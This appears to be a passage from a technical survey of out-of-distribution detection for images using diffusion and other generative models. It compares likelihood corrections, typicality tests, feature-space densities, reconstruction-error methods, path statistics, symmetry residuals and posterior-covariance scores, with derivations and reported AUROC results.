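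The correction does not always help. *Resultant* (2024) shows that it improves the average gap between OOD and ID scores only if the background model gives OOD data a higher average log-likelihood than ID data. House numbers probably meet this condition when the training data are CIFAR-10, but images with more detail than the training data may not. Even when the condition holds, the gain can be too small to make detection work. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, adding noise of variance 1 to the ID data gives a background model with variance 2 and a score of $\lVert x\rVert^2/4$ plus a constant. The half-variance samples then score 384 nats below the ID samples on average, instead of 768, but the AUROC is still practically zero.

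The corruption rate also needs tuning. Ren and colleagues tuned it on a second OOD dataset, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN experiment, but they report that simulated OOD data can also work.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid both the second model and the tuning. They compress the image with an ordinary lossless format such as PNG and subtract the file size $L(x)$:

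$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. A compressor that needs few bits for an image implicitly treats it as probable, so the file size acts as the negative log-likelihood of a very general background model. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and file size was stronger than −0.9. File size alone would therefore have ranked the images about as well, or as badly, as the models did.

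With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100. The 0.736 is probably too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared the OOD images with the training images. Unseen CIFAR-10 images reached 0.618 in the same comparison, so part of the 0.736 reflects the difference between seen and unseen images. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose only from 0.526 to 0.535 for CIFAR-100 and fell from 0.642 to 0.589 for Tiny ImageNet. The correction removes the advantage of simple images, but it helps little when OOD images are about as complex as the training data and differ only in content.

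### The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio

Goodier and Campbell obtain the background term from the diffusion model itself. Fine detail affects the denoising error mainly at low noise levels, so they treat the error at those levels as the background likelihood and compare it with the error over all levels.

Let $T$ be the number of noise levels and $k$ a threshold below $T$. $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the weighted average error over all levels, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the average over the levels below $k$. With higher values meaning OOD, the detection score is

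$$s(x) = \mathcal{L}_T(x) - \mathcal{L}_k(x).$$

Goodier and Campbell define their ratio with the opposite sign, so that a low value indicates an OOD image.

To compute it, they make 100 copies of the image and add noise to them at levels spread evenly over the whole range. The network predicts the noise in each copy, and the weighted absolute errors give $\mathcal{L}_T$. Only some of the noise levels are below $k$, so they repeat the procedure $T/k$ times to collect enough errors for $\mathcal{L}_k$. In total, an image takes 300 network evaluations when $k = T/2$ and 2,100 when $k = T/20$.

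A little algebra shows what the score measures. The average over all levels is a mixture of the average below $k$ and the average above it, which we can call $\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}$. Substituting this mixture gives

$$s(x) = \left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}(x) - \mathcal{L}_k(x)\big).$$

An image therefore looks OOD if it is hard to denoise at high noise levels compared with low ones. MNIST digits showed this pattern with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST. (The published algorithm combines the repeated low-noise errors with a log-sum-exp instead of an average, which mostly adds a constant.) Neither term is the log-density of a proper probability distribution, so the optimality of true likelihood ratios does not apply to this score.

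Goodier and Campbell tested 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images for each of two dataset pairs and reported these AUROCs:

| Training data and OOD data | Uncorrected | $k=T/2$ | $k=T/3$ | $k=T/5$ | $k=T/10$ | $k=T/20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.947 |

The uncorrected figures probably have a reversed sign, as the previous section explained, but the corrected ones may not. If the evaluation treated higher values as ID throughout, that would be wrong for the uncorrected loss but right for the ratio as Goodier and Campbell define it. The correction would then have raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.059 to 0.964, a much larger gain than the table shows.

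The threshold $k$ matters little in these tests, which is fortunate because finding the best value requires OOD images. A more serious limitation is that the OOD images in both pairs are simpler than the training data. If OOD images have more fine detail than the training data, their large errors at low noise levels lower the score. For example, a model trained on SVHN already separates CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly with the plain likelihood score, and the correction could make the separation worse. A hospital that expects some scanners to produce smoother images and others to produce noisier ones would need to test both cases.

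### Flagging unusual likelihoods

The typicality test, which flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, avoids the choice of a background model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, define the detection score for a single input as

$$s(x) = \big|-\log p(x) - H\big|,$$

where $H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. For a batch of inputs, the test uses the batch average in place of $-\log p(x)$. The alarm threshold comes from applying the same formula to batches drawn at random from held-out ID data, so the method needs no OOD data at any stage.

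The typicality test loses some accuracy on single inputs because it also gives high scores to ID images in both tails of the distribution. Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID and OOD inputs are Gaussian with the same spread, and the plain likelihood score has an AUROC of $a$. The typicality test then has an AUROC of $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. An inverted likelihood score with $a = 0.09$ becomes a typicality score with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.91 for reversing the sign. But if $a$ is 0.52, as it was for CIFAR-100, the result is 0.50, because the ID and OOD likelihoods overlap too much for the test to separate them.

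*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* applies the test to single images with a stronger diffusion model. The model splits an image into a small, coarse version and the detail needed to restore it, using either a wavelet transform or a similar decomposition called a Laplacian pyramid. One diffusion network models the coarse version, and another models the detail given the coarse version. Both transforms preserve volume, so the log-densities of the two parts add up to the log-density of the whole image without a correction term.

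When trained on CIFAR-10, the wavelet version reached an AUROC of 0.74 against SVHN and the pyramid version 0.71, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary diffusion model. Even 0.74 is weak for such different data, although both versions perfectly separated single-colour images and random noise from CIFAR-10. A cascade built from plain downsampled copies, which does not preserve volume and has only a looser bound on the likelihood, reached 0.43 on SVHN. A volume-preserving transform leaves the true density of every image unchanged, so the improvement over the ordinary model must come from what the networks learned. The wavelet model also fitted the data better, at 2.35 bits per dimension against 2.49.

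Density of states estimation generalises the typicality test to several statistics. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) compute one or more statistics $T(x)$ from a trained model and estimate how often each value occurs in the training data. With a kernel density estimate $q$, the detection score can be written as $s(x) = -\log q(T(x))$. If the log-likelihood is the only statistic, this works much like the typicality test, but further statistics can catch inputs that the log-likelihood misses. In the Gaussian example, the image whose values are all exactly 1 has an ordinary log-density, but its pixel variance is zero, which would identify it as OOD. Goodier and Campbell list an AUROC of 0.973 for the method with a Glow model on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The detector's designer still has to choose statistics that will take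 unusual values on future OOD inputs.

### Disagreement between models

All these corrections rely on one trained model, whose density may simply be wrong in places where it had no training data. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train five models from different random starting points and use

$$s(x) = -\operatorname{mean}_i \log p_i(x) + \operatorname{var}_i \log p_i(x).$$

WAIC is short for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistical estimate of how well a model will predict new data. The variance across the five models helps detect misplaced probability if each model misplaces it in a different region, but not if all five make the same error. The variance also doesn't help if the density is right but the input is untypical. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this second limitation themselves with models fitted to Gaussian data, where the centre of the distribution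 still looked the most normal.

They were therefore surprised that the score detected house numbers with models trained on CIFAR-10. It doesn't work reliably with other models and data. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.221 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST with five models of their own, while Goodier and Campbell's comparison lists 0.766 for the same pair. Nalisnick and colleagues also object that there is no rigorous argument for why the score should detect OOD inputs. Since training and scoring take five times as much computation, it is hard to recommend the score as a first choice.

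### From pixels to features

Ding and colleagues argue that pixel likelihoods fail because two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel, while two unrelated pictures with similar colours can have similar pixel values. They pass each image through a frozen encoder, a network that turns it into features $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers describing its content. They then train a small diffusion model on the features of the ID images. The detection score is $-\log p(\phi(x))$, which they compute with the probability-flow ODE. Training takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

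They tested 11 encoders. For nine of them, the ID data were photographs from ImageNet-1K, and the OOD data came from four datasets, three far-OOD and one near-OOD. With a vision transformer (ViT) as the encoder, the diffusion model's AUROC averaged 0.952. The two other methods that need no labels at the detection stage did worse on the same features. KNN, which measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example, reached 0.925, and Residual, which measures how far a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, reached 0.929. Giving the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class raised its AUROC to 0.964, slightly above the 0.962 of the best competing method that uses labels.

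Ding and colleagues also tried a medical task, training on image patches of tumour-free lymph-node tissue from the PCam dataset and treating patches with tumours as OOD. With an encoder trained on histopathology images, the likelihood score reached an AUROC of 0.894, but the FPR95 was 45%, so the detector would be far from sufficient on its own.

Järve and colleagues ran a similar experiment under stricter conditions. Their encoder was a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional classifier, trained only on the ID dataset and its labels. They trained a variational diffusion model on the encoder's 512 features and evaluated it with OpenOOD, a public suite of datasets and reference methods. They tested both the full likelihood and a simpler score that uses only the Gaussian density at the ODE's endpoint, without the correction for changes in volume.

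On CIFAR-10, the full likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.873 for near-OOD data and 0.917 for far-OOD data. The simpler score did a little better, at 0.894 and 0.925, and the best reference methods reached 0.906 and 0.935. The full likelihood no longer showed the inversion on house numbers, where its AUROC was 0.933. But on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it fell to 0.522 for near-OOD data and 0.638 for far-OOD data.

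This seems to contradict the strong results of Ding and colleagues on ImageNet-1K. The choice of OOD data can't be the main reason for the difference, because both studies use three of the same datasets. On one of these, the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist, Ding and colleagues report 0.991 with the ViT, while Järve and colleagues report 0.622. The ResNet-18 features still contained the necessary information, since KNN reached 0.940 on iNaturalist with the same features. Even a single Gaussian with independent coordinates beat the diffusion model on ImageNet-200, scoring 0.709 on near-OOD data and 0.772 on far-OOD data.

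The diffusion model itself had therefore learned a poor density. Järve and colleagues suspect that it was too small for 200 classes or badly tuned. The type of encoder may also have contributed, because Ding and colleagues got weaker results with convolutional encoders too (averages of 0.817 to 0.832). Ding and colleagues suggest that the large number of features, from 2,048 to 2,560, is the cause, but that can't explain the failure with only 512. They also mention that convolutional features have a lopsided distribution because the networks cut off negative values. This would fit both studies, though neither tested it.

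Järve and colleagues found a more robust score for the same diffusion model. They compute the denoising error at the highest noise level separately for each of the classifier's five most likely classes, and test whether one class fits clearly better than the others. On ImageNet-200, the score reached 0.809 for near-OOD data and 0.857 for far-OOD data. However, it depends on class labels and is not a likelihood.

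### How much the encoder contributes

The encoder may account for most of the detection performance. The ViT was trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the ID data, so the result of 0.952 is label-free only in that the diffusion model used no labels. The best way to check is to vary the encoder and the detector one at a time. The first seven rows below come from Ding and colleagues and the last two from Järve and colleagues. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over the OOD datasets where there are several.

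| ID data | Encoder | Training of the encoder | Diffusion likelihood | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | ViT | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| ImageNet-1K | DINOv2 | 142 million images, no labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet-1K | DINO | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50d | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| ImageNet-1K | MAE | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |
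| PCam | UNI | Histopathology, no labels | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| PCam | DINO | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| CIFAR-10 (far-OOD) | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, with labels | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet-200 (far-OOD) | ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, with labels | 0.638 | 0.932 |

The objection is largely right. On tumour detection, replacing DINO with the histopathology encoder UNI raised the AUROC of the likelihood score by 0.28, while replacing KNN with the likelihood score changed the AUROC by only about 0.01 with either encoder. With a second histopathology encoder, the likelihood score was about 0.04 below KNN, still a much smaller difference. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders differ more than the methods do and name sensitivity to the encoder as a limitation. Moving from pixels to features also doesn't rule out an inversion. With MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing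 parts of images, the likelihood score was inverted on iNaturalist, with an AUROC of 0.414.

Labels and extra data are not essential, however. DINO was trained only on ImageNet-1K images, without labels, and its features still gave an AUROC of 0.872. Järve and colleagues used encoders trained only on the ID dataset, although with labels. They also avoided spectral normalisation, a constraint on the encoder that earlier studies had used, because it can improve the features and so make a density model look better than it is.

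Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features and found that models that fit ID data better also detected OOD inputs better. On CIFAR-10, the full likelihood of Järve and colleagues outperformed simpler density estimates on the same features, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.873 against 0.692 for a single Gaussian. But KNN, which fits no density model, reached 0.906. Its main disadvantage is the need to choose $k$, which Ding and colleagues point out requires a calibration dataset. A builder who already has a good encoder should therefore try KNN first and adopt the diffusion model only if it does better.

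A detector also cannot find differences that its encoder discards. Choi and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that solves its task from a single pixel and ignores the rest of the image. Any input with an ordinary value at that pixel would look normal. Similarly, an encoder that has learned to ignore differences between scanners would hide the kind of change that went unnoticed in the mammography programme. Neither study tested a change of scanner, so a hospital would have to check this with images from at least two machines before relying on the features.

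## Scores from denoising error and from the path through noise levels

The main alternatives to the covariance scores use a diffusion model's outputs without turning them into a density. DDPM-OOD and LMD damage an image, repair it with the model and measure how far the result is from the original. DiffPath and GEPC use the score function. DiffPath summarises how this function changes on the way from the image to pure noise, and GEPC measures how consistent it remains under flips, rotations and shifts.

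### Repairing a noised image

An older tool for the same purpose is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and expands it again. The length of the code is hard to choose. If it is too short, the network loses even ID images, and if it is too long, OOD images survive as well. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, replace the code with noise. Light noise leaves most of the image intact, while the heaviest noise removes everything and the model produces an unrelated picture. One trained model therefore covers the whole range between these extremes. Their method, DDPM-OOD, has four steps:

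1. Add noise to the image at 100 levels, spread evenly over the 1,000 levels used in training.
2. From each noisy copy, run the usual generation process down to a clean image.
3. Compare each of the 100 results with the original in two ways. One is the mean squared error over the pixels. The other is LPIPS, the distance between the two images' features in a pre-trained image classifier.
4. Convert each of the 200 distances to a z-score, using its mean and standard deviation on held-out ID images, and average the z-scores.

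With a fast sampler, this takes 5,050 network evaluations per image. Using only 25 starting levels reduces that to 1,225 and lowers average AUROC by less than 0.01.

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the method reached an AUROC of 0.979, almost entirely because of LPIPS, which reached 0.985 alone, while the squared error alone reached 0.402. For CIFAR-10 against faces, the squared error did better, with 0.703 compared with 0.505 for LPIPS. The wide range of noise levels also matters. When Graham and colleagues used only the lowest fifth of the noise levels, the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST fell from 0.974 to 0.697.

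They also trained a model on each of six types of medical image, such as hand X-rays and head CTs, and used the other five types as OOD data. The AUROC was never below 0.993. However, distinguishing images of hands from images of heads is much easier than detecting that an image came from a new scanner.

The SVHN result has been hard to reproduce. Heng and colleagues got 0.390 with their own implementation, while Javid and colleagues list 0.944. The 0.390 is close to the result for squared error alone, so the implementations may differ in how they use LPIPS, but this is only a guess.

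### Masking and inpainting

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMD ("Lift, Map, Detect"), which erases part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. LMD divides the image into an 8 × 8 checkerboard and blanks out every other square. The diffusion model fills the gaps, starting from pure noise and lowering the noise level step by step. After each step, the algorithm overwrites the visible squares with the original pixels, noised to the current level, so that the new content has to fit its surroundings. LMD repeats the whole process ten times, swapping the blank and visible squares each time. The detection score is the median LPIPS distance between the reconstructions and the original.

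The mask has to leave enough context for the model to restore the image. With a single large square blanked out in the middle, the model can't restore even a familiar digit, and the AUROC for MNIST against a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters was 0.479, compared with 0.984 for the checkerboard mask.

LMD reached an AUROC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This fell to 0.155 when Liu and colleagues replaced LPIPS with the mean squared error, but was still 0.976 when they kept LPIPS and damaged the image with noise instead of a mask. The distance measure therefore matters far more than the kind of damage. LPIPS relies on a classifier trained on labelled photographs, so that classifier accounts for part of LMD's performance, just as the encoder accounts for much of the performance of feature likelihoods. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, LMD reached only 0.607 with LPIPS and 0.713 with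 features from SimCLRv2, another pre-trained network.

LMD is also slow. Javid and colleagues found that it needed 10,000 network evaluations and 191 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, while their version of DDPM-OOD needed 350 evaluations and 3.6 seconds.

### Why the denoiser repairs simple images better

Javid and colleagues explain the inversion of the squared error by decomposing the difference between OOD and ID errors into two terms. Their analysis covers a single application of the denoiser, not the many steps of DDPM-OOD or LMD. Let $p$ and $q$ be the ID and OOD distributions, and let $D_p$ and $D_q$ be the ideal denoisers for data from each. The derivation uses both denoisers, although a detector has access only to $D_p$.

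For ID data, the average reconstruction error at a given noise level is

$$V_p = \mathbb{E}_p\lVert x - D_p(x_\sigma)\rVert^2 ,$$

which is the lowest error that any denoiser can achieve on them. $V_q$ is the corresponding minimum for OOD data, with $D_q$ as the denoiser. To find the error that $D_p$ makes on OOD data, write

$$x - D_p(x_\sigma) = \big(x - D_q(x_\sigma)\big) + \big(D_q(x_\sigma) - D_p(x_\sigma)\big).$$

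For a fixed noisy input $x_\sigma$, the second bracket is constant. The first averages to zero, because $D_q(x_\sigma)$ is the mean of the clean OOD inputs that could have produced $x_\sigma$. The cross term therefore vanishes when we square the sum and take the average, which leaves $V_q$ plus the average squared difference between the two denoisers. Subtracting the ID error gives

$$\Delta = \underbrace{V_q - V_p}_{\text{denoisability gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_q(x_\sigma) - D_p(x_\sigma)\rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

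By Tweedie's formula, the mismatch equals $\sigma^4$ times the average squared difference between the two score functions, so it is at least zero. The denoisability gap can be negative, and the average reconstruction error is lower for OOD data than for in-distribution data whenever $V_p - V_q$ is larger than the mismatch.

This happens in the earlier one-dimensional example. The ID data have mean 0 and variance 4, and at $\sigma = 1$ the ideal denoiser returns $0.8\,x_\sigma$, with an average error of 0.80. Suppose the OOD data have mean 0 and variance 1. Their own ideal denoiser returns $0.5\,x_\sigma$, with an average error of 0.50, so the denoisability gap is −0.30. The mismatch is $0.3^2 \times 2 = 0.18$, which brings the total to −0.12, so the OOD data have the lower error. Moving the OOD data away from the centre increases the mismatch, but their mean must be more than 1.73 from 0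 before the ID data have the lower error.

In an image with 3,072 independent values of this kind, a difference of 0.12 per value adds up to 369, while the noise-averaged error of ID images has a standard deviation of only about 13. Almost every OOD image would then have a lower error than almost every ID image.

The denoiser can therefore reconstruct simple OOD images better than training images only if two conditions hold. The OOD images must be easier to denoise, and the ID denoiser must denoise them almost as well as one specialised for them would. Images of house numbers, which have large smooth areas, plausibly meet both conditions for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

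The likelihood score has the same weakness. If we add up the two terms over all noise levels, using the weights from the likelihood bound, the denoisability gap becomes the difference in entropy and the mismatch becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Whether ID or OOD inputs have the larger denoising error can also depend on the noise level. Suppose ID inputs are −1 or +1 with equal probability and every OOD input is 0. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the ideal denoiser usually returns a value near −1 or +1, and the average error is about 0.07 for ID inputs and 0.64 for OOD inputs. At $\sigma = 2$, the noise makes the two ID values hard to distinguish, so the denoiser's estimates are closer to 0, the correct value for OOD inputs. The average error is then about 0.80 for ID inputs and 0.17 for OOD inputs. Javid and colleagues prove a similar reversal for ID data on two parallel sheets with the OOD data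 halfway between them.

The test of this explanation on images used the two dataset pairs with the strongest inversion, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-100 against SVHN. A denoiser trained on SVHN stood in for $D_q$. It made smaller errors on SVHN images than the CIFAR denoisers made on CIFAR images, so the denoisability gap was negative. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of this gap. Trained networks are not ideal denoisers, but the sum of the estimated gap and mismatch came within 8.3% of the observed difference at all noise levels and within 1.3% at the lower ones.

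Reconstruction error alone gave an AUROC of 0.148 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.122 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. With SVHN as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, the AUROC was 0.993. Exchanging the datasets reverses the sign of the denoisability gap, so both terms raise the error of the OOD images. The inversion can occur even with an ideal denoiser, so better training is unlikely to remove it. Because the derivation depends on squared error, it doesn't apply to LPIPS.

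### The path from image to noise

DiffPath, the method of Heng and colleagues, does not reconstruct anything. It follows the probability-flow ODE from the image towards pure noise. The velocity along this path, $-\sigma\,\nabla\log p(x_\sigma)$, is also the network's estimate of the noise in the image. The procedure is as follows:

1. Follow the path in ten steps and record the predicted noise at each step.
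2. Subtract successive predictions to estimate how fast the predicted noise changes, which indicates how the path bends.
3. Add up the entries of the predicted noise over all pixels and steps, then their squares, then their cubes. Do the same for the rate of change. This gives six numbers per image.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the six numbers of the ID training images. The detection score of a new image is the negative log-density of its own six numbers under this mixture.

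A simpler detector would flag an input as out-of-distribution whenever the norm of the score function is large. Heng and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is a weighted sum of the squared differences between their score functions along the path. Distributions that are far apart must therefore have different score functions, but the theorem does not determine which score function has the larger norm.

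In the one-dimensional example, the score function at $\sigma = 1$ is $-x_\sigma/5$. Its square averages 0.20 for the ID data, 0.08 for OOD data with variance 1 and 0.68 for OOD data with variance 16. A detector that flags large norms as OOD would therefore tend to rank the variance-1 data as more in-distribution than the ID data, and a detector that flags small norms would make the same error on the variance-16 data.

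The mixture in step 4 makes this choice unnecessary, because it gives a high detection score to any unusual value, whether large or small. Density of states estimation works the same way with statistics such as the log-likelihood. When the density was fitted to a single statistic from a model trained on ImageNet, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.856 for the norm of the predicted noise and 0.965 for the norm of its rate of change.

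Several statistics together can detect inputs that a single norm misses. Reversing the sign of every pixel roughly mirrors the path and leaves its norms unchanged, so the rate of change alone could not distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their negatives (AUROC 0.500). The six statistics together reached 0.994 because the sums of first and third powers keep the sign.

Inversion can still occur with the mixture, because OOD images will look more normal than most ID images if their six numbers cluster where those of ID images are most common. This may have happened when Javid and colleagues ran DiffPath on SVHN against faces and got an AUROC of 0.328. Heng and colleagues report 0.979 for the same pair, also with a model trained on faces, so the result seems to depend heavily on the particular network.

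Only step 4 requires ID data, so the same diffusion model can be used for many tasks. Across 12 dataset pairs, a model trained on CelebA faces had an average AUROC of 0.931, and one trained on ImageNet had 0.850. An untrained network scored 0.501. The CelebA model's lead came mainly from the pairs that included faces, so training on relevant images still helps. A hospital could try a public model and fit only the mixture to its own images, but Heng and colleagues warn that models trained on ordinary photographs may not suit medical images.

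They also found that resizing images can distort the results. Their ImageNet model takes 64 by 64 pixel images, so they had to enlarge CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, and shrink face images. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces was 0.999 because of this difference in blur. It fell to 0.502 when they first shrank the faces to the size of CIFAR-10 images and then enlarged both in the same way.

*Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, a successor by Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, combines the path statistics with denoising error. It replaces the predicted noise with the squared difference between predicted and true noise, and gives more weight to areas where the image and the accumulated predictions differ in structure. It again fits a Gaussian mixture to six numbers. Abdi and colleagues expect larger errors on OOD images. This is not always true, but the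 mixture can also flag images with unusually small errors. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, this method reached 0.812 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and DiffPath reached 0.729.

### Consistency under flips, rotations and shifts

If mirror images are as common in a dataset as the originals, an image and its mirror image have the same density. The score function at the mirrored image is then the mirrored score function at the original. *GEPC* uses departures from this rule as a detection score.

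The procedure first adds noise to the image and computes the score function. It then transforms the noisy image, computes the score function again and undoes the transformation on the result. The residual is the squared difference between the two score functions, divided by the squared size of the original one. The procedure averages the residual over seven transformations: two flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, one-pixel shifts in two directions, and the identity, which leaves the image unchanged.

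All tuning uses ID images. The procedure keeps the noise levels at which the residual varies least across ID images, relative to its mean. It can then fit a density to the ID residuals at each level, so that the detection score reflects how unusual a residual is, as in DiffPath. With two noise levels, scoring an image takes 16 network evaluations. Javid and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 0.29 for DiffPath.

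*GEPC* uses a Gaussian with variance $v$ in each of $d$ dimensions to show why the norm of the score function is not enough. The average squared norm of its score function is $d/v$, whatever its mean $\mu$. The squared difference under a change of sign, averaged with the identity, is $2\lVert\mu\rVert^2/v^2$, which depends on the mean. But this example compares the score functions of different distributions, while a detector has only one frozen model. If that model is a Gaussian centred at zero, the squared difference is zero for every input, however far the input is from the mean.

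The same is true of any ideal denoiser for perfectly symmetric ID data. The test therefore depends on the network's errors. Training keeps the score function nearly symmetric where there are many training images, but hardly constrains it elsewhere. The symmetry may not break for a particular OOD image, especially if the network's design helps preserve it.

The published results fit this explanation. With a single model trained on faces, the AUROC was 1.00 whenever faces were the ID data. When the ID data was CIFAR-10, which the model had never seen, the AUROC was 0.842 against SVHN and 0.554 against CIFAR-100.

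The residual also maps where the symmetry breaks. On radar images of the sea, a model trained on ordinary photographs produced maps that highlighted ships and their wakes. A radiologist could use such a map to see which part of an image caused an alarm. But the method needs data with approximate symmetries, and according to *GEPC*, strongly oriented images may require other transformations. Chest X-rays are an example, because the heart normally lies to the left and the image has a clear top and bottom.

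## Computing a score from the posterior covariance

The covariance scores, unlike reconstruction error, depend on how much the denoiser's output changes when the noisy input changes slightly. For an ideal denoiser, this rate of change gives the posterior covariance, which describes how much the plausible clean images differ from one another. EigenScore adds up the largest eigenvalues of this covariance. SCOPED combines the sum of all the eigenvalues with the norm of the score function. DUO makes a similar measurement inside the network and combines it with reconstruction error.

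### Miyasawa's identity

Given a noisy input $x_\sigma$, the clean image $x$ has the posterior density

$$p(x \mid x_\sigma) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(x_\sigma; x, \sigma^2 I)}{p(x_\sigma)} .$$

To see how this density responds to a change in the noisy input, take its logarithm and differentiate with respect to $x_\sigma$. The Gaussian factor contributes $(x - x_\sigma)/\sigma^2$. The denominator contributes minus the score function, which is $-(m - x_\sigma)/\sigma^2$ by Tweedie's formula, where $m$ is the posterior mean. The sum is

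$$\nabla \log p(x \mid x_\sigma) = \frac{x - m}{\sigma^2} .$$

A small shift of the noisy input therefore makes clean images on that side of the mean more plausible and those on the other side less plausible. The mean moves in response, and it moves further if the plausible images are more spread out. To calculate how far, differentiate $m = \int x\,p(x \mid x_\sigma)\,dx$, using the fact that the derivative of a density is the density times the derivative of its logarithm:

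$$J = \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[x\,(x-m)^\top \mid x_\sigma\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma] .$$

The last step holds because $x - m$ averages to zero, so replacing the first $x$ with $x - m$ changes nothing. Rearranging gives Miyasawa's identity,

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma] = \sigma^2 J ,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser, the matrix of its derivatives. If a model shrinks the image by $\alpha$ before adding noise of standard deviation $\beta$, and we differentiate with respect to this shrunken input, the factor is $\beta^2/\alpha$ instead of $\sigma^2$, as Javid and colleagues show.

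In the example with ID values of −1 and +1, the ideal denoiser is $\tanh(x_\sigma/\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and $x_\sigma = 0$, its slope is 4, so the identity gives a posterior variance of $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. This is the largest possible value, because −1 and +1 are equally plausible. At $x_\sigma = 1$, the slope is only 0.005 and the variance 0.001, because the clean value was almost certainly +1.

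Shoushtari and colleagues note that the trace of the posterior covariance, averaged over noisy ID inputs, equals the ideal denoiser's average squared error on ID data. For a single input, the trace is the squared error expected if the input is ID, while the reconstruction error is the squared error that actually occurs. The two can differ greatly for an OOD input. When the ID data are Gaussian with variance 4 and $\sigma = 1$, an input of 20 has an average reconstruction error of 16.64, but its posterior variance is 0.80, the same as for any ID input. EigenScore relies on the covariance being larger for OOD inputs, which holds for the value 0 in the first example but not for the value 20 in this one.

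### What the eigenvectors and eigenvalues describe

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the posterior covariance is a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns. Each eigenvector also has 3,072 entries, so we can display it as an image. We can add this pattern to the denoiser's estimate, or subtract it, to get other plausible clean images. The eigenvalue is the variance of the plausible clean images along that pattern. The first eigenvector is the pattern along which they differ most.

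*On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (Manor and Michaeli, 2023) computed such patterns for heavily noised photographs of faces. One eigenvector changed the colour of a moustache, another the thickness of the lips, and another how far the mouth was open. In microscope images, the leading eigenvectors changed the size of cells and whether a wall divided them. The noise had made each of these details uncertain, and most of the patterns affected only a small part of the image.

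An eigenvalue of the posterior covariance gives only the variance along its eigenvector, so it can't distinguish two separate possibilities from a smooth range of them. For one noisy handwritten digit, moving along the third eigenvector changed a 4 into a 9. Manor and Michaeli used higher derivatives of the denoiser to estimate the whole distribution along this direction and found two peaks, one for each digit. The denoiser's estimate lay between the peaks and was less plausible than either.

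### Finding the largest eigenvalues

Computing the whole Jacobian is rarely practical. For the 32 by 32 image it has 9.4 million entries. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it has 39 billion, which would take up about 155 gigabytes at ordinary precision. But finding the largest eigenvalues only requires multiplying the Jacobian by a few vectors, and two evaluations of the denoiser are enough to approximate each product:

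$$Jv \approx \frac{D(x_\sigma + c\,v) - D(x_\sigma - c\,v)}{2c} .$$

Here $v$ is a direction in image space and $c$ is a small number. The denoiser's curvature distorts the result if $c$ is too large, and rounding errors distort it if $c$ is too small. Manor and Michaeli limited rounding errors by running their networks in double precision. They also used a one-sided difference, $(D(x_\sigma + cv) - D(x_\sigma))/c$, which needs only one new evaluation per direction but is less accurate for the same $c$. Automatic differentiation would give the products without this approximation, but the version they considered requires a backward pass through the network. Finite differences reduced memory use by a factor of six for one image-restoration network.

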